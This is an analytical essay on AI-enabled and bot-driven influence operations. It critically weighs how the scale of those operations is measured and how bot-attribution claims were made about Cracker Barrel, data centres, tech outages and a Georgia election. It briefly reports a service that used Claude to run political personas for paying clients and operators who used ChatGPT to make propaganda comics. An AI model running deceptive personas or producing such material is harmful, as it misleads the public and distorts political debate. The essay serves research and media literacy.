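In an earlier OpenAI report, no operation rose above Category 2, according to The Decoder. Two have since been rated Category 4 because they placed articles on news sites, which doesn't show that AI has made propaganda more persuasive. Both did badly on social media, where Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. No Bell placed its articles largely under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who doesn't seem to exist but whose byline appears on 53 articles. Invented freelancers with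 no political aim have also fooled editors.

An operation in a higher category can have a smaller audience. Trolling Stone ranks above Fish Food, even though Fish Food's most popular tweet probably had more readers than an article on a regional Argentine site. This order makes more sense if the scale measures how many barriers an operation has crossed than if it measures influence.

A Category 4 rating also doesn't show that an operation changed what the outlets covered. Trolling Stone tried to improve the image of the alleged cult leader, Konstantin Rudnev, but he had been in the international news since April 2025, and the operation's Facebook pages date from October. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that influence can be measured only against what would probably have happened without the campaign, and the scale doesn't include that comparison.

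*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* identifies a different problem with the scale, which suits campaigns meant to go viral but can miss those that quietly build relationships inside a community. Its example is a service that Anthropic described in April 2025, which used the company's Claude model to run political personas for paying clients. The kind of swarm feared by Schroeder and colleagues could work on a few town forums for a year and still rate low on the scale.

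The reports also cover only operations that somebody caught, and an AI company mostly sees those that use its own models. In one exception, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, but the most viewed Takaichi meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had only 108 views. By the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI may have missed its more successful posts.

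### Cracker Barrel's logo

On August 19, 2025, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel replaced its logo, a man leaning on a barrel, with plain text. It dropped the new design a week later. Most figures about the dispute come from PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media for businesses, including some from its second article, *The Politics of the Cracker Barrel Logo Rebrand*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
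|---|---|
| August 18 | Only 350 posts on X mention the company |
| August 19 | The company unveils the logo; meme and activist accounts run by people attack it as "woke" within hours |
| First 24 hours | Automated posting peaks, with many calls for a boycott |
| August 21 | The dispute is at its most visible on X |
| August 26, by 11:11 a.m. Eastern time | President Trump tells the company to restore the old logo |
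| Later on August 26 | The company agrees |
| Late September | News outlets report that bots inflated the backlash |

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash* (2025) gives the time of Trump's intervention, and its *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025) reports that the company dropped the new logo.

The first day matters most, but PeakMetrics does not break down its figures for that day by hour. It says that people with large followings began the attack and bots then repeated it, which is plausible but cannot be checked without hourly counts. PeakMetrics also gives no times for the first news stories, so it is unclear whether newsrooms were following the bots, the activists or the targeted company's own announcement.

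PeakMetrics flagged 44.5 percent of a sample of 52,000 posts from the first 24 hours of the Cracker Barrel dispute as likely automated. The share was 24 percent for the whole period to September 5, during which more than two million posts mentioned the company. Consultants hired by Cracker Barrel during the dispute attributed 32 to 37 percent of the critical activity in the days after the announcement to fake accounts, according to investingLive's *Bots create a viral narrative that shapes opinions of real people* (2025), which quotes *The Wall Street Journal*. The three estimates are compatible because they cover different periods and only the consultants' figure is limited to criticism.

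The claims that bots were responsible all come from firms with something to gain. PeakMetrics ends its article about the bots by telling companies that traditional monitoring tools are no longer enough, and it gives no error rate for its detector. The consultants were working for a company that had an interest in finding that its critics were fake.

For comparison, PeakMetrics classed 27 percent of ordinary posts about a software outage as automated in November 2026. If its methods were similar in both years, 24 percent may be a normal share of automated posts for a big topic on X. The 44.5 percent on the first day is better evidence of unusual automation.

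The clearest sign of automation is that 70 percent of the boycott posts used identical phrasing, with some accounts repeating the message 10 to 20 times. But people copy slogans too. PeakMetrics also counted only 39,763 boycott posts by August 27, compared with more than 472,000 about the logo or rebrand. Identical phrasing is also odd for what PeakMetrics calls "AI-driven bots", because a simple script could have produced it, and a language model would mainly have added varied wording.

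PeakMetrics concludes that bots "did not originate the dissatisfaction" but manufactured its scale. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong, because about 1.5 million posts remain after removing every flagged one. Bots did enlarge the topic, but post counts can't show by how much, since some of the people who wrote the remaining posts may have joined in because bots had made the complaint look popular.

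The bots could also have influenced the news through Trump, who called the customer response "the ultimate poll". If he was judging that response by what he saw on social media, it included posts by bots. But well-known conservative commentators were also attacking the logo, and he could have learned of the dispute from them or from the news.

### Data centres and the 200,000 accounts

OpenAI's June 2026 report also covers "Data Center Bandwagon", a campaign probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments. Its operators posed as Americans on X and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They joined the debate late and took the subject from existing journalism. In one case they asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about electricity prices. The accounts posted such material next to links to real news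 stories. OpenAI gave the campaign no category but found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

X announced a much larger discovery in August. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* quotes the company as identifying "a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts". Only 200 of them were posting about data centres in a way that X thought could manipulate the debate. X gave no figures for views or engagement, no details of the link to China, and no explanation of what the other accounts were doing. The cartoons and the complaints about bills resemble those in OpenAI's report, but that isn't enough to show that the same people were responsible.

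Two hundred accounts could matter if enough people followed them. With 1,000 real followers each, they might have reached up to 200,000 people. Fake accounts that OpenAI connected to Tech and Tariffs had few or no followers, and with so few, the 200 accounts would have reached almost nobody. Without X's data, there's no way to tell which estimate is closer.

Critics replied that Americans had reached their own view of data centres. Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn't Create America's Data-Center Revolt* (2026) cites a national survey in which 61 percent of people opposed new data centres in their area in June and July, up from 49 percent in March. The survey came before X's announcement, but that proves little, because the accounts could have been posting for months beforehand. The lack of engagement in OpenAI's case is a better argument, because a campaign that hardly anybody saw can't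 explain a rise of 12 percentage points. People whose electricity bills have gone up would also know that without foreign accounts.

OpenAI and X both run their AI models in data centres, so they benefit if opposition to data centres looks foreign and is easier to dismiss. That makes it easier to believe OpenAI's admission that the campaign achieved little, but it's also a reason to want more evidence from X than a count of accounts.

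### Outages and an election

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, several banks and the software company Workday within about a week, and the US aviation regulator grounded flights for four hours. PeakMetrics analyzed posts about six of the outages and found that suspected bots wrote roughly 30 percent of the posts that promoted conspiracy theories (Sabin, 2026, *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*).

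For the Workday outage, bots wrote 34 percent of the conspiracy posts and 27 percent of the other posts. The seven-point difference is some evidence that bots favoured the theories, but it is a much weaker result than a reader might infer from "nearly a third". Sabin gives no comparable baseline for the other outages.

The outages themselves started this topic, but bots may have amplified the idea that they were all connected, which would be an effect at the third level of agenda-setting. Suspected bots posted identical messages tying Microsoft's outage to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and to bank failures in Japan and Paraguay. People made such connections too. More than half of all posts about Chase bank's outage linked it to other disruptions, and PeakMetrics attributed 28 percent of those to bots. The remaining posts that made the link were therefore at least 36 percent of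 the whole conversation about Chase.

The idea reached Congress. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked for briefings. Nothing in the report suggests that either man got the idea from a bot. Several large systems had failed in the same week, often without a clear explanation, which alone would make many people suspicious. Speculation about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, once the outage had lasted more than 12 hours.

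The claims about Georgia's race for governor are less well supported. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), broadcast the night before the election, reported an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection. In periods including debate week, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts that Cyabra classed as inauthentic. This figure is a peak and covers only replies, not all posts about the race. Hundreds of the accounts also showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another.

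These accounts mostly replied to other posts, joining conversations that had already begun. Cyabra's marketing chief said the accounts look for inflammatory real conversations and amplify them. They attacked both candidates, and Cyabra couldn't tell who ran the accounts or why. If the Ohio findings from 2022 apply here, the likeliest effect was on the tone of the two campaigns. Nobody has reported testing this or checking whether any newsroom changed its coverage.

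### When the bots become the news

News stories about bots can spread between outlets faster than anything the bots post. Axios published Sabin's article at 5 a.m. Eastern time on November 19. Political Wire published *Bots Amplified Conspiracy Theories About Tech Outages* (2026) 94 minutes later, and the Russian outlet Life.ru published *Банки, почта и самолёты* (2026) about four hours after that. Both credited Axios, so this is intermedia agenda-setting with a known source. These warnings about bots could also introduce the conspiracy theories to readers who had never seen them.

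News reports often exaggerate findings about bots. Carter (2025), in *Bots and AI propelled Cracker Barrel backlash*, wrote that "about half of that social media outcry was fake", but that figure covered only the first day of the dispute. OpenAI found that a Chinese campaign had achieved almost nothing, yet the headlines of Sharp (2026), *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, and Hawkins (2026), *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers*, both implied that it had worked. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* was more accurate, reporting that the effort had achieved "basically nothing". Although the campaign failed, the coverage still brought data centers and China's supposed power over American opinion into the news.

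Stories that blame bots for a controversy can also discredit people who mean what they say. Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* suggested that bots were a more plausible explanation than lots of people caring about the restaurant, although PeakMetrics had found that people began the complaints. Another TechRadar headline reported that Republicans had called on the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese operation.

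In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, posts on X claimed that supporters of Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK had suddenly gone quiet, suggesting that Russia had been running them. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views, and the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated one of the claims. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that the most cited chart measured web traffic, and mainly reflected Yandex's own search crawler, rather than activity on social media accounts. Graphika, which sells analysis of online networks, also counted posts in the AfD communities it follows. There were 40,365 on the Sunday after the strikes began, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. The count had recently changed by as much as 38 percent in a week.

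Graphika's test shows that the claimed silence never happened. These communities could still contain Russian accounts, since accounts run from elsewhere would have kept posting. The suggestion that large groups of voters were fake had drawn millions of views, more attention than most of the actual fake accounts in OpenAI's reports received.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure, because confusion about who is real serves them just as well as a successful deception would. In the hospital example, the local paper might discover the bots a month later and report on them, which would put waiting times back on the front page. The hospital's managers could then tell a patient who really had waited 11 hours that the complaints had come from a bot farm.
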